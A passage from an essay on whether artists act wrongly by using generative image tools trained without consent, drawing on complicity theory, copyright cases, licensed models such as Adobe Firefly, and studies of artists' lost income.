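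In a report on AI training (advance version, May 2025), the US Copyright Office concluded that some training would be fair use and some would not. It considered that companies go beyond fair use when they use vast numbers of works commercially to make competing material, especially if they got the works illegally. Courts don't have to follow the report. In October 2026 the Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents copyright owners, was still urging a New York court to reject OpenAI's defence, partly on the grounds that a market in training licences now exists. A federal appeals court has also ruled against a defunct legal research startup, but noted that the case did not concern generative AI, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*.

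Visual artists have their own case, *Andersen v. Stability AI*, against Stability AI, Midjourney, DeviantArt and Runway. PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026) reports that the judge has moved the hearing on whether to certify a class and whether to decide the case without a trial to 29 September 2027.

In Britain, Getty dropped its claim about training during the trial because it lacked evidence that Stability AI had trained the model there. The High Court found that the model stores no copies, but left open whether training itself was lawful. Getty took the copyright ruling to the Court of Appeal in November 2026, but the appeal won't settle every UK question about AI and copyright, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*. In the European Union, an adviser to the highest court has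 suggested that Google could be liable when Gemini's answers infringe copyright (Law360, *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*), which concerns what a model produces more than how its makers trained it.

Even if the companies win a final ruling, Ines can't infer from it whether they wronged anyone. Fair use is use without permission, so a court that finds it has decided only that the law didn't require permission, not that the artists gave it or had no reason to mind. *Copyright, Learnright, and Fair Use* proposes a new legal right over training because machines can process so much material, which illustrates the gap between what the law allows and what artists may reasonably object to. *ARTificial*, an essay in the Yale Law Journal, warns against treating the unethical and the illegal as the same thing. That warning also applies to rulings against the companies. If a company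 loses only because it downloaded pirated copies, the ruling doesn't address the complaint of artists whose pictures were on the open web.

### Three ways to share in a wrong

Even if the companies wronged the artists by collecting their pictures, Ines took no part in it. A critic who blames her has to explain how using the model connects her to what the companies did.

One answer is that an artist who uses such a model contributes to the wrong. In *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin treat complicity as a matter of degree, which depends on how bad the main wrong is, how responsible the helper is for her own act, how much the act contributes, and how far she shares the wrongdoer's purpose. A subscriber today cannot contribute to work that a company finished in 2022, but companies keep training new models with money from subscribers and in the expectation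 of more. If she contributes to anything, it is to the next collection of pictures.

Christopher Kutz, in *Complicity* (2000), gives much less weight to the size of a person's contribution. He uses the example of the 1945 bombing of Dresden, in which so many aircraft took part that one airman's absence would have changed nothing. Kutz argues that each airman is still accountable because he intentionally took part in what they did together. This argument applies very well to an engineer who assembles a training set, but poorly to a customer. An illustrator who generates a stormy sky intends to finish a book cover, not to help a company gather pictures.

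An artist may also be connected to the wrong by benefiting from it, even if she did nothing to cause it. *Automating Ambiguity* (2022) compares pictures made with models trained on tainted data to ivory carvings and blood diamonds. Daniel Butt argues in *On Benefiting from Injustice* (2007) that people who gain from an injustice can owe something to its victims even if they had no part in it, because someone who sincerely condemns an injustice can't be content to keep its proceeds. In *Benefiting from Wrongdoing and Sustaining Wrongful Harm* (2016), Christian Barry and David Wiens set a stricter condition. They argue that innocent beneficiaries have special duties to the victims only if taking or keeping the benefit sustains the harm. Someone who buys blood diamonds meets this condition because the money pays for more violence.

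Both accounts concern people who gained without choosing to, so an artist who knowingly uses a generator is, if anything, in a worse moral position. But neither account implies that she must refuse the tool. On Butt's view, she might instead owe the artists whose work trained it a share of what she gained. One artist quoted in *When Algorithms Meet Artists* (2025) asks for something similar, a tax on companies and individuals who use AI art trained on an artist's work.

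The third connection is endorsement. On this view, using the tool expresses approval of how the company made it, whatever the consequences. An illustrator who posts a generated picture and praises the generator does express something like approval, but a retoucher who removes a lamp post with generative fill expresses hardly any. The view also implies, uncomfortably, that an artist who hides her use endorses less than one who admits it. Endorsement might make sense as a worry about her own integrity and what she is prepared to go along with, but then the explanation no longer involves the harm to other artists.

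### "My use makes no difference"

Artists often reply that the companies would do the same without them. In *Rethinking the Ethics of GenAI in Higher Education*, de Fine Licht (2025) defends this reply for universities, and it applies more strongly to a single illustrator. The models already exist, market forces drive the development of new ones, and one customer's refusal has no measurable effect.

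One well-known reply to the argument that a single subscription makes no difference comes from Shelly Kagan. *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011) describes a butcher who orders chickens 25 at a time. Most purchases have no effect on the next order, but one in 25 triggers an order for 25 more birds, so on average each purchase adds one chicken to the butcher's orders. The same reasoning applies to pictures. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company collects a billion more pictures without consent for every ten million new subscribers. An artist who subscribes has a one-in-ten-million chance of triggering the next collection, so her subscription leads on average to 1,000,000,000 ÷ 10,000,000 = 100 more pictures being collected.

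This argument is weakest where it assumes that the company responds to subscribers in steps of that kind. Mark Budolfson has objected that real supply chains contain waste and slack, so one customer's chance of changing an order may be far below the average. AI companies are probably an extreme case. They raise money from investors for models that they plan well before they know how many illustrators will subscribe, and few of their customers are illustrators.

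Julia Nefsky argues in *How You Can Help, Without Making a Difference* (2017) that an act can help to bring about a result even if the result would have been the same without it, provided that the result is still open and might fail to come about partly because too few people acted that way. Whether companies will go on training models without consent is arguably still open. Refusing to use such models can therefore help to stop the practice, and Ines has a reason to refuse even if no single refusal makes a difference. But she can't help to prevent the collection of pictures for a model already on her hard drive, because that has already happened. Nefsky's condition also doesn't settle how strong Ines's reason is, which is what an artist with rent to pay most needs to know.

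De Fine Licht finds the argument from indirect effects stronger. One university's relaxed policy may encourage others to relax theirs, which can make a practice seem normal. Artists can have the same effect, though obscure ones will have little influence. A celebrated illustrator who starts generating backgrounds may change what hundreds of students think is acceptable.

De Fine Licht also objects to the idea that taking part in a wrongful practice is wrong regardless of effects, because applied consistently it would forbid most of what a university does. Similarly, an illustrator who won't deal with any company that trains on pictures without consent should close her Instagram account, and her computer probably contains minerals from badly run mines. The objection is fair against a rule that forbids any connection to wrongdoing, but using a generator is a closer connection than most, because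 what the customer gets is made out of the disputed pictures.

### Four harder cases

A designer generates one picture, free of charge, for a food bank's poster. She contributes almost nothing to any future training, and the benefit goes to people who need it. Endorsement is the most likely of the three connections because the poster is public, though few passers-by will read it as a comment on copyright. The good cause matters less than the alternatives, because if a public-domain photograph would have worked as well, using the generator did nothing extra for the people the food bank serves.

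Someone who runs a free model on a home computer pays the company nothing and sends it no prompts. They contribute almost nothing to the company and, if nobody knows about the use, barely endorse it either, but they benefit as much as any other user. Barry and Wiens's condition would permit a hobbyist to make birthday cards this way. It probably would not permit an illustrator to sell the results to publishers in competition with the artists whose pictures trained the model, because her sales would continue the harm. On Butt's view, even the hobbyist could owe a little. If someone is sure that the home user does nothing wrong, their argument against using these models probably rested mainly on contribution.

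An artist who finds her own paintings in the training data may feel that using the model only recovers something from the people who took her work. She can waive her own complaint but not anyone else's, and hers is a few pictures out of billions. In the story of the stolen wheat, she is a farmer eating bread made mostly from her neighbours' grain, and if she pays for the bread, she is also paying the thief. The only charge she can easily answer is that she endorses the taking.

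An illustrator who has lost much of the use of her hands, and who can work professionally again with a generator, has a far better reason to use one than an artist who wants to work faster. If no model trained with consent can do the job, she must either use one trained without it or leave her profession. It is hard to believe that she should leave to avoid a contribution to the harm that nobody could detect. The companies that made her access depend on other artists' unpaid work are to blame.

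*Precarity and Solidarity* (2024), a study of queer and disabled fiction writers, found that they regarded generative AI tools as unethical, mainly because of pirated training data. None of the queer disabled writers in the study saw training as similar to sampling in music. They also didn't find AI useful for writing meant to express themselves, so they had little to lose by objecting, and they can't speak for a painter who needs its help. But their answers are a good reason not to assume that disabled artists want their need for AI used to defend everyone else who uses it.

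### Need, justification and excuse

Economic need is a more common reason than disability, and it can serve as a justification or an excuse. A justification shows that the act was right in the circumstances, while an excuse admits that the act was wrong but reduces or removes the person's blame. A man who breaks a cabin window to get out of a blizzard has a justification, while one who breaks it because somebody is threatening him may have only an excuse.

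Need can justify using a generator if enough depends on the job. If Ines will lose her flat and has a child to house, her duty to the child seems weightier than her tiny part in a company's wrong. Lepora and Goodin similarly hold that an aid agency in the Rwandan refugee camps of the 1990s could be complicit and still right to stay, even though feeding the refugees also fed the militias who had carried out the genocide. Needing the money for a better holiday wouldn't justify much, though a contribution this small might not need much justification.

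Suppose instead that Ines's reasons don't fully justify using the model, but a client's deadline, an overdraft and a week without sleep made refusing very hard. This excuse makes her less to blame, but using the model is still wrong. The artists whose pictures trained it still have a complaint, mostly against the company. Ines has a reason to stop when she can afford to, and perhaps to pay something back in the meantime. If her use were fully justified, she would have less to make up for, though she might still regret it.

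Pressure also excuses only the person under it. A studio that orders its concept artists to generate their first drafts can't excuse itself by citing the artists' fear of losing their jobs. Much of the responsibility then moves to the studio, and some to clients who set prices and deadlines that only a generator can meet. But artists can easily overestimate their own need, and one who had a good excuse for using a generator in a desperate month may keep using it routinely after the need has passed.

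### Those who think no excuse is necessary

Many people, including artists, would find this discussion of excuses faintly insulting. Powell, in *No, Midjourney and other AI is not stealing your work*, thinks the accusation of theft hides an economic interest. On this view, the honest reason to give people for not using Midjourney commercially would be "I think you should pay me instead". Artists are entitled to want the work, but a publisher who buys a cheaper cover doesn't wrong the painter who hoped to sell it one, just as a family didn't wrong a portrait painter by going to a photographer.

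Goetze discusses the legal scholars Lawrence Lessig and Jessica Litman, who argued long before image generators that strong property rights online mostly serve large rightsholders and hinder people who make things. A right to forbid training might have the same effect. Film studios and picture agencies would license their archives, while an illustrator with two hundred pictures might receive a few dollars. Artists also disagree about payment. About half of those in the 2023 survey by Lovato and colleagues said they needed no compensation for the use of their work in training.

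Powell's view is reasonable, and an artist who has thought it through and uses the tools is not making excuses. But the view addresses a complaint about money, and many artists object that nobody asked their permission. The half who wanted no compensation can't consent for the other half. The view also doesn't cover everything people do with generators. Someone who believes that training is simply learning can still condemn an art director who types a living illustrator's name into a prompt to avoid hiring her, for the same reason they would condemn paying a person to imitate her style.

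## Whether an artist can still avoid generative tools

A model trained on licensed work is the obvious option for an artist who objects only to training without consent, and several companies sell one. Adobe's Firefly is the one most professionals will encounter, because it powers Photoshop's generative features and Adobe has marketed it from the start as a "commercially safe" alternative to Midjourney.

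### What goes into a licensed model

The European Union's AI Act requires companies to publish a summary of the data they used to train a general-purpose model. Adobe's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) reports that Firefly Image Model 5 was trained on more than a billion images. Adobe licensed some from rightsholders and took others from open collections such as OpenImages, whose photographs carry licences that let anyone reuse them. It also searched Flickr and museum websites for works in the public domain, and used images generated by another of its models. Adobe obtained further datasets from third parties outside its licensing deals and named none of them, though the form asks for names only when the datasets are publicly known. The summary gives no proportions, so outsiders can't tell how many of the images came from the unnamed datasets.

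Consent means something different for each source. A photographer who put pictures on Flickr under an open licence in 2009 agreed to let strangers reuse them, but probably imagined a school project or a blog. Contributors to Adobe Stock, the company's picture agency, signed a contract that Adobe says already permits training, and Adobe gives them no way to opt out.

Each year Adobe pays contributors a bonus based on how many of their pictures it considered for training and how many licences were sold for those pictures. It made the fourth payment on 17 September 2026. Adobe sets the amount at its discretion and makes no promise about future years. For three months after the payment, it lowered the minimum withdrawal from $25 to $1, which suggests that many bonuses were very small.

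Gerald Carter founded Diversity Photos, an archive of pictures of people from minority communities, and in 2018 he signed an agreement for Adobe to distribute them. PetaPixel's *He Tried to Stop Adobe From Training its AI* (2026) gives his side of the dispute that followed; Adobe did not comment. The contract let Adobe use the pictures for "developing new features and services", which Carter took to mean improvements to the shop. After Firefly launched in 2023, he asked Adobe to remove his pictures from the training data, and Adobe replied that the contract covered their use. He refused a bonus of $1,173.93, about ten cents for each of nearly 12,000 pictures. An arbitrator dismissed all but one of his claims, and he dropped the last because he couldn't afford to continue. He is now asking a court to set the ruling aside.

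Even if Adobe reads the contract correctly, Carter signed it before generative image products existed, so he can't have had them in mind. He also had concerns besides money, since in 2021 he had sent back a five-figure sum to Shutterstock, another picture agency, which wanted to train a model on the same archive.

The person who consents to an image's use in training may also not be the only artist whose work went into it. Bloomberg Government's *Adobe’s ‘Ethical’ AI Firefly Used Rivals’ AI Images for Training* (2024) reported that Adobe had trained Firefly partly on AI-generated pictures, including some from the rivals it criticised. Someone who makes a picture in Midjourney and uploads it to Adobe Stock can agree to its use in training, but can't agree on behalf of the painters whose work was used to train Midjourney. Adobe still counted AI-generated submissions towards the 2026 bonus.

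Other companies have tried stricter arrangements. Getty Images launched a generator in 2023, trained on its own library, and promised contributors a share of the revenue, which is closer to a royalty than a discretionary bonus is. The composer Ed Newton-Rex founded Fairly Trained, a non-profit that certifies other companies' models, in January 2024, after he resigned from Stability AI over its view that training was fair use. Its original rules required a developer to own the training data, take it from the public domain or under a suitable open licence, or have a contract that supplied it specifically for training. A 2018 distribution agreement like Carter's would seem not to qualify. But a certifier deals with whoever holds the rights, so a photographer whose agency signed for all its contributors may still learn of the deal only afterwards.

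A well-run licensed model can meet artists' demand for consent and partly meet their demand for pay. It doesn't give credit, because a generated sky doesn't come with a list of the photographers whose pictures trained the model. It also doesn't address concerns about energy use, craft or solidarity. Carter complains that Firefly now produces the kind of picture he used to sell, which a larger bonus would not have changed.

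Payment for training data is popular, at least in principle. Adobe's *How creative pros are using Generative AI*, published in October 2025, reports a survey run with the research firm Advanis in which 83% of creative professionals agreed that artists should be compensated when companies train models on their work. Adobe has an interest in this result because it pays contributors and many competitors don't, so a general expectation of payment makes its product look better, especially while nobody specifies the amount. The same survey found that 99% of creative professionals used generative AI, which is hard to reconcile with the 2026 study in which 85% of visual artists refused to. Adobe was asking about the pressures of producing marketing content and probably reached a different group of people. The 83% figure is more believable, and it is compatible with the 2023 survey in which about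 half of respondents wanted no payment themselves.

Choosing a licensed model also doesn't settle what else the artist's money supports. Authors have sued Adobe over SlimLM, its family of small language models. The complaint in *Tanzer v Adobe Inc* (2026) alleges that Adobe developed them with a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books, and contrasts this with its payments to Firefly contributors. If the allegation is right, Ines could pay for a model trained with consent and help fund one trained without it. Adobe also offers outside models, and Fast Company Middle East reports that it defends this as "customer choice".

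### Tools that arrive with the update

Artists who want no generative AI at all, licensed or not, still get the tools with software they already pay for. Shibu reported in *Adobe Says Creators 'Need to Embrace' AI* that in 2024 an Adobe executive told customers they needed to embrace AI, and that the company had no plans for versions without it.

That spring iBcampion (2024), in *How to turn off Photoshop's "Generative AI feature"*, asked on Adobe's forum how to turn the feature off without disconnecting from the internet. An experienced user replied, "just avoid using them?", and suggested hiding the floating bar that offers the tools and changing a crop setting. By October an Adobe employee was telling users that the company was looking into a proper switch. Adobe's PDF program, Acrobat, already has one. Adobe's *Turn off generative AI features* explains that the features are on by default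 and that a single checkbox removes them.

Advising artists to avoid generative tools is reasonable if they can tell which tools those are. In November 2026 the New York Times decided that its freelance photographers couldn't. *AI labels in Photoshop 2027 and The New York Times' restriction* (2026) describes an email telling them not to use Photoshop 2027 on assignment, because some features use AI "in ways that may not be apparent to users" and can leave labels in a photo's metadata, the hidden fields that record how it was taken and edited. The Times barred the whole version rather than listing features to avoid. Adobe adds these labels automatically when someone uses certain generative tools, citing transparency laws in California and the European Union, and users can't switch them off.

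The newspaper was concerned with readers' trust rather than the use of artists' work in training, but its photographers faced the same practical difficulty as an artist with a rule against generative AI. Photoshop's Remove tool, one of the upgraded features, can now take out an object's shadow and reflection along with the object. For small repairs in Lightroom, Adobe's program for photographers, an adviser on the company's forum suggested the older Heal tool because it isn't generative. Two photographers with the same rule could remove the same lamp post and get much the same picture, but one would have broken the rule by using a generative tool.

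Accidental use of a generative tool is also difficult to undo. In the 2026 forum thread *will content credentials ever be optional*, a user deleted every generated layer, leaving only a blank white one, and found that the file still carried the label. Another user explained that Photoshop keeps a record that the file went to Adobe's servers for AI processing, whatever the file contains afterwards.

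The photojournalist Brian Palmer (2025) proposes that Adobe sell a separate program, "Photoshop Neutral," for editing pictures but not fabricating them. He thinks it might help rebuild public trust in news photographs. Without such a program, photographers on Times assignments can stay on Photoshop 2026, but the installer deletes the older version unless they untick a box. Generative tools in the 2026 version may also write labels.

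Leaving Adobe is harder. In June 2024 the US government sued the company over its fee for cancelling an annual plan in the first year, which was half of the remaining monthly payments. At a hypothetical price of 60 dollars a month, an artist who cancelled after four months would owe half of the remaining 480 dollars, or 240 dollars. For most professionals, though, the fee is surely a smaller obstacle than changing how they work. An illustrator has years of layered files, custom brushes and practised shortcuts, and publishers who expect files in Adobe's formats. A retoucher may have no clients who accept other formats.

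The alternatives suit some artists much better than others. In August 2024 James Cuda, the head of the company that makes the iPad drawing app Procreate, said he hated generative AI and promised to keep it out of the company's products. That may be enough for an illustrator who mostly draws, but it is little use to someone who lays out magazines. Such a promise also lasts only as long as the company wants to keep it, although customers have some influence. Celsys, the Japanese company behind the drawing program Clip Studio Paint, announced a built-in image generator in late 2022 and dropped the plan within days when users protested.

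An artist like Ines can still avoid generative tools, usually by giving up a function or a program rather than her trade. But she has to keep track, after each update, of which features to avoid.

### One book cover, six uses

Suppose Ines has painted a fox in a foggy wood and scanned the painting. Software could help her at several points, and she has to decide which uses her principles rule out.

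An illustrator who paints a fox for a book cover could use AI at several stages. After she scans the painting, *noise reduction* removes speckle, *background removal* separates the fox from the rest of the picture so that the designer can place the title behind its ears, and *generative expand* adds the two centimetres of sky that the publisher needs. Before painting, she could generate a *reference image* of a fox in the right pose and light and paint from it, as Rockwell painted from photographs. She could also generate an *underpainting*, the rough layer of colour and shadow beneath a finished picture, and paint over it. Or she could *generate the whole cover* instead of painting it.

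The entries below are rough judgements, and other artists would fill in some of them differently.

| Use | Who might lose paid work | Would buyers want to know? | What Ines hands over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise reduction | Almost nobody | Hardly any | Cleaning |
| Background removal | People who cut out pictures by hand | Few | Tracing an outline |
| Generative expand | Perhaps nobody | Some | A strip of sky |
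| Reference image | A photographer or a life model | Some | Pose, light, part of the composition |
| Underpainting | Rivals, if she can now take more jobs | Most | Composition and colour |
| Whole picture | Any cover illustrator | Nearly all | Everything but the idea and the selection |

The table has no column for consent because every row would have the same entry. A program that removes noise or finds the edges of a fox may also have been trained on other people's photographs without their permission. If Ines objects to that, she has no obvious reason to object only to software that makes pictures. Her rule would exclude a background remover trained on scraped photographs but allow a generator trained with consent. Applying the rule therefore requires knowing how each model was trained, whatever its task, and software companies seldom publish that information.

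She could reply that noise reduction doesn't compete with the photographers whose work it was trained on, while a generator does. This is a good reply, but her objection is then about other artists' income instead of consent, and for income the order of the rows does matter.

If her concern is solidarity, she would draw the line elsewhere. If nobody would have hired a second painter for two centimetres of sky, generating it takes no job from anyone. According to the National Newspaper Association's *New tools in Photoshop elicit warning*, people used to fix a picture that was too narrow by enlarging it and cropping the top or bottom, so the software replaces a bad compromise. The reference image is more troubling in this respect because a photographer could have sold her one, even though nothing generated appears on the printed cover.

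A publisher that commissioned a hand-painted cover would probably see little dishonesty in noise reduction and a great deal in a generated underpainting. Labels are a poor guide to this difference. On a cover 15 centimetres wide and 23 high, a two-centimetre strip of generated sky across the top is about 9% of the picture. Adobe's label can distinguish a modified picture from a wholly generated one, but it would apply to the fox with that strip of sky and not to a fox that Ines copied on paper from a generated picture. Most people would say that the copied fox depends more on AI.

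Craft is the vaguest basis for deciding which tools to avoid. Delane Barrus, a digital illustrator whom Adobe quotes in its survey report, uses AI to alter parts of a picture that he would otherwise paint by hand, but doesn't usually generate whole images. By contrast, the Calgary animator Lucky Leggott told Sedivy (2026), in *Artificial Art?*, that the work and building technique are the core of art. They feel that even ordinary digital animation tools can make the work "less genuine", and sometimes return to traditional art as a palate cleanser. Leggott's worry is older than generative AI and doesn't provide a natural boundary between it and other digital tools.

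Nobody can say exactly how much generated material turns a painted cover into a generated one. Ines can still have a good reason for drawing a line somewhere in the middle rows, though not for its precise place. She may also be wise to draw it earlier than her reasons require. If she allows two centimetres of generated sky, she will soon meet a cover that needs five, and then one with a missing tree, and she will judge each small step badly when she is tired and has a deadline. "Nothing generative" is cruder than her principles, but she can remember it in those conditions. It will sometimes make her refuse a use that harms nobody.

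### Paul Freeman's residency

Calgary Public Library's *2026 Creative in Residence* (2026) offered $8,000 for ten weeks to an artist who used AI "ethically as a collaborative partner". The call didn't define "ethically" or request any documents about where an applicant's models came from. A former artist-in-residence's petition against the post drew 2,809 signatures, Sedivy reports. Many signatories said no use of such models could be ethical.

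The library chose Paul Freeman, who had been making art from other pictures for about thirty years. In the 1990s he arranged collages on a photocopier, divided the result into a grid, enlarged each piece and repeated the process until the picture covered a wall. He kept the odd marks that the copier introduced. Heer (2026), in *The Work of Art in the Age of Infinite Production*, watched him do something very similar with AI. Freeman split a small image into four and slowly grew each part, generating variation after variation of a scene full of insects. He used his own software, which ran on the computer in front of him. He had never opened a command-line window before, and Anthropic's Claude had written most of the software on his instructions, with some help from ChatGPT.

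Freeman had given up Adobe's generative fill because of cost and speed rather than ethics, according to LiveWire Calgary's *Calgary Public Library’s AI artist’s controversial residency draws to a close* (2026). He said the models tend towards stock photographs, and he tried to steer them away from these by approving or rejecting each piece. He believes AI art is ethical as long as it is original and intentional.

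His case is strong on craft. He makes a long series of choices in pursuit of something the software wouldn't produce unprompted, and Heer thought the result clearly came from the same mind as the earlier work. He also didn't hide his use of AI, which his job title mentioned. It is hard to name an illustrator who would otherwise have been commissioned to make a billion-pixel picture of insects, though another artist might have had the residency.

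None of this answers the people who signed the petition, because their complaint was mostly about consent. Having Claude write the program gave Freeman control over how he worked, but it didn't change what the image model had learned from, and it added a second model that had learned from other people's writing and code. In Calgary Public Library's *Using AI as a Collaborative Tool to Create Artwork*, he doesn't dismiss the idea that theft can be involved in building the models, but replies that every artist he knows absorbs everything they have seen and draws on it later. This is the comparison between training and learning again, and Freeman's skill as an artist doesn't make it stronger. His early collages offer a slightly better defence, since they sometimes used other people's pictures too. But the pieces of a collage usually stay visible, so a photographer can recognise her picture and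 object.

Heer notes that Leggott sat on the jury for the residency. Leggott also sat on a public panel where, Sedivy writes, all three artists saw no place for AI in their own practice. This need not be a contradiction, since an artist can keep AI out of their own work and still help choose someone who works differently. But anyone who believes that the models are unjust to other artists would find it much harder to sit on that jury.

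## Lost work and lower fees

Ines can't stop her rivals from using generative tools, even if she keeps them out of her own covers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a cover pays $1,500 and takes either Ines or a rival ten working days. The rival starts generating his first drafts, finishes in four days, and offers to work for less. The publisher doesn't care how artists make covers, so it soon pays everyone the lower fee.

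| Fee for a cover | Rival's pay per day (4 days) | Ines's pay per day (10 days) |
|---|---|---|
| $1,500 | $375 | $150 |
| $900 | $225 | $90 |
| $600 | $150 | $60 |

At $600 the rival earns $150 a day, the same as when he painted by hand for $1,500. But if he went back to painting by hand at the new price, his daily pay would fall by 60%. Competition can therefore make refusing AI expensive even if no client asks for it and the artists who use it end up no better off.

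The table's comparison holds only if the rival can fill the days he saves with other paid work. If the publisher gives each painter one cover a month, the rival gains only time off, and Ines loses no more income than he does until the publisher also shortens the deadline.

Artists can lose income whether or not they use AI, and those who refuse to use it can also earn less than those who do. Economists have decent estimates of the first loss but very few of the second, which is *g* in the earlier formula.

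### Freelance platforms

In *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment*, Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024) examined the work histories of about 81,000 freelancers on Upwork, a marketplace where clients hire people for small remote jobs. They compared freelancers who sold design and art with those in less exposed trades, before and after DALL-E 2 and Midjourney came out in 2022. This method, called difference-in-differences, uses the change in the second group to estimate what would have happened to the first without the new tools.

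Designers and artists got 2.1% fewer jobs a month and earned 5.2% less. Freelancers in the data averaged only about $200 a month on the platform, so the loss was around $10 a month. But Hui and colleagues could see only people whose profiles were still active in April 2023, when their data end. Anyone who had already left the platform is missing, which probably makes the losses look smaller than they were.

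Freelancers with the best records lost more than others. In Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?*, the same economists suggest that the tools let less experienced freelancers produce comparable work, so clients saw less reason to pay extra for a reputation. The losses were still growing when the data ended.

In *Who Is AI Replacing?*, Demirci, Hannane and Zhu report that job posts for image creation fell by 17% after image generators appeared. Their dataset covered 1.4 million posts from July 2021 to July 2023, according to The Decoder's *Generative AI reduces demand for some freelance jobs*. The 17% fall is much larger than the 2.1% fall on Upwork, perhaps partly because Hui and colleagues measured jobs per remaining freelancer. If artists leave as posts disappear, those who stay lose fewer jobs each.

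Demirci and colleagues also found that the writing and coding jobs most open to automation became scarcer, but the remaining jobs were more complex and paid better. If illustration changed in the same way, artists who refuse to use AI would find fewer jobs and more competition for each, but some of those jobs would be good.

All these figures describe the first generation of tools. The most recent evidence comes from OpenAI and Upwork, which both have an interest in the answer. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026) compares Upwork posts from the first halves of 2025 and 2026. Art and illustration fell by 0.14 percentage points to 1.10% of all posts, losing about a ninth of its share. Graphic and presentation design also fell by 0.14 points, but from a much larger base, so its share barely changed. Video and animation rose by 1.38 points to 9.98%.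 These are shares, so the number of illustration posts could still have risen if total posts grew enough.

Chin and colleagues also found that fixed budgets were about 52% higher in AI-related posts than in other posts of the same category and month. They counted a post as AI-related if it asked for AI skills, required AI tools or involved improving something AI had made. An artist who refuses the tools has to pass over many of those jobs. The figure doesn't show that an illustrator could raise her income by half by adopting AI, because it covers every trade on Upwork and a larger budget may be for a larger project. Earlier Upwork research, which Chin and colleagues cite, suggests that small jobs that involve only running an AI tool have become more common but pay less than they did.

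### Who gains when generated pictures go on sale

One large stock-image marketplace provides unusually good evidence about the second kind of loss, because it labels AI images. It began accepting them in December 2022 but, for legal reasons, banned them from pictures of real brands and from news images. In *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, Goldberg and Lam (2025) collected 3.3 million images under 1,841 search terms, 395 of them brands, and compared what happened to the terms where AI images were allowed with what happened where they were banned.

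Prices on this marketplace are uniform. A buyer might pay $30 a month for ten images, and an artist gets about $1 for each one used. Competition can't lower that fee, so artists lose sales instead.

Ryan Institute's *Generative AI & Creative Goods* (2026), the abstract of a talk by Goldberg, has the newest estimates. Production of new images rose by 136%, the number of active artists by 47%, and total sales by 82%. But images made without AI fell by 15%, their sales by 28%, and the number of active artists who didn't use AI by 29%.

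These percentages also allow a rough estimate of how each group did. The table shows the results, starting from 100 artists, 100 new images and 100 sales in a marketplace without AI images.

| | Without AI images | Artists not using AI | Artists using AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active artists | 100 | 71 | 76 |
| New images | 100 | 85 | 151 |
| Sales | 100 | 72 | 110 |
| Sales per artist | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.45 |

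On this estimate, artists using AI sold over 40% more per person than those who didn't. They sold more because they uploaded about 1.7 times as many images, though each image was less likely to sell. About a quarter of their 110 sales replaced sales that other artists would have made, and the rest were new. Buyers got more choice, and the marketplace, which keeps about two-thirds of the price, gained from nearly every extra sale.

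Average sales appear not to have fallen among artists who kept working without AI, but this is misleading because Goldberg's abstract suggests that low-quality artists left, so the remaining ones should have sold more than the old average. My calculation also assumes that each artist sells only one kind of image, but some may sell both, and some of the missing 29% may have switched to AI instead of leaving. The estimates also vary between versions of the paper. In the 2025 version, the number of active artists rose by 88% and total sales by 39%.

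Most of the growth in Goldberg and Lam's data came from new sellers. In *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*, Kim, Jin and Lee (2026) found the same pattern on Pixiv, a Japanese site for anime and manga art where many artists use free pictures to attract paying subscribers. NovelAI, a generator specialising in that style, launched in October 2022. By November, about 22% of new illustrations on the site were AI-generated, but fewer than 0.5% of established artists had adopted AI.

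Kim and colleagues compared illustrators with comic artists, who need characters to look the same from panel to panel, something the AI tools of 2022 did badly. Illustrators who didn't use AI cut their uploads by 10.1% relative to comic artists, and those who linked to commercial pages cut theirs by 14.3%. Their pictures also attracted fewer bookmarks. Some illustrators may have stopped posting out of anger or to keep their work out of training data. But uploads fell furthest for the franchises where AI pictures were most common, which suggests that competition also contributed. The most exposed illustrators responded by drawing characters from more franchises and avoiding the tags that AI users favoured.

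Zhang et al. (2023), in *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Market Equilibrium*, studied a Chinese platform where customers commission art and reached a much more favorable conclusion. After an image model leaked in 2022, average prices fell, but orders and total revenue rose, and established artists gained most. Much of the new demand came from individuals with simple needs, who apparently would not have commissioned anything at the old prices. Artists who objected to the model would have benefited only if the new customers also came to them, at the lower prices.

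Artists who use AI can have mixed feelings about what they gain from it. *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026) draws on interviews with 30 Bangladeshi freelancers. Of the 11 in design and media, ten used generative tools, and seven said AI was replacing human work. Mostafizur Rahman, a graphic designer, said a logo that used to take three to five days now takes AI at most 15 minutes, and that many people were losing their jobs as a result. He uses AI himself, and is in much the same position as Ines's rival at $600, who can't afford to stop.

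### What artists report

PetaPixel's *58% of Photographers Have Lost Work to Generative AI* describes a January 2026 survey by the Association of Photographers, a British trade body. About 600 of its 3,000 members replied, and 58% of them said they had lost work to AI. Members also licensed 65% fewer commissioned images than a year before. Yet the same photographers reported a 10% rise in income.

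These answers can both be true. A photographer who lost a £500 job to AI and won a £2,000 job elsewhere would count towards both figures. Photographers who gave up the trade have probably also left the association, so the average income may reflect only those still working. One member's turnover fell by more than 60%.

The survey's estimate of money lost is much weaker because it appears to come from only 29 people, about one in twelve of those who had lost work. PetaPixel gives the total as "£1,012 million ($1.4M)", which must mean about £1 million, and the average as £34,900 a person. Dividing the total by the average gives 29. People with large losses may also have been the most willing to give a figure.

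People who have lost work have more reason to answer a survey about it. The 58% who reported losing work comes to about 348 photographers. The true share would be under 12% if none of the 2,400 members who didn't reply had lost work, and 92% if all of them had. Neither extreme is likely, but the survey alone isn't enough to narrow the range.

Respondents may also be wrong about the cause, because clients who stop calling seldom explain why. An assistant may now generate the pictures, the client's budget may have shrunk, or another photographer may have charged less. An artist can be sure she lost work to AI only if the client says so or she sees a generated picture where hers would have been. She may also blame a slow year when the work went to a rival who used AI. The same doubt applies to the almost half of UK illustrators who reported lost work in Ocula's *Generative AI Has Taken Work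 From Almost Half of UK Illustrators* (2026).

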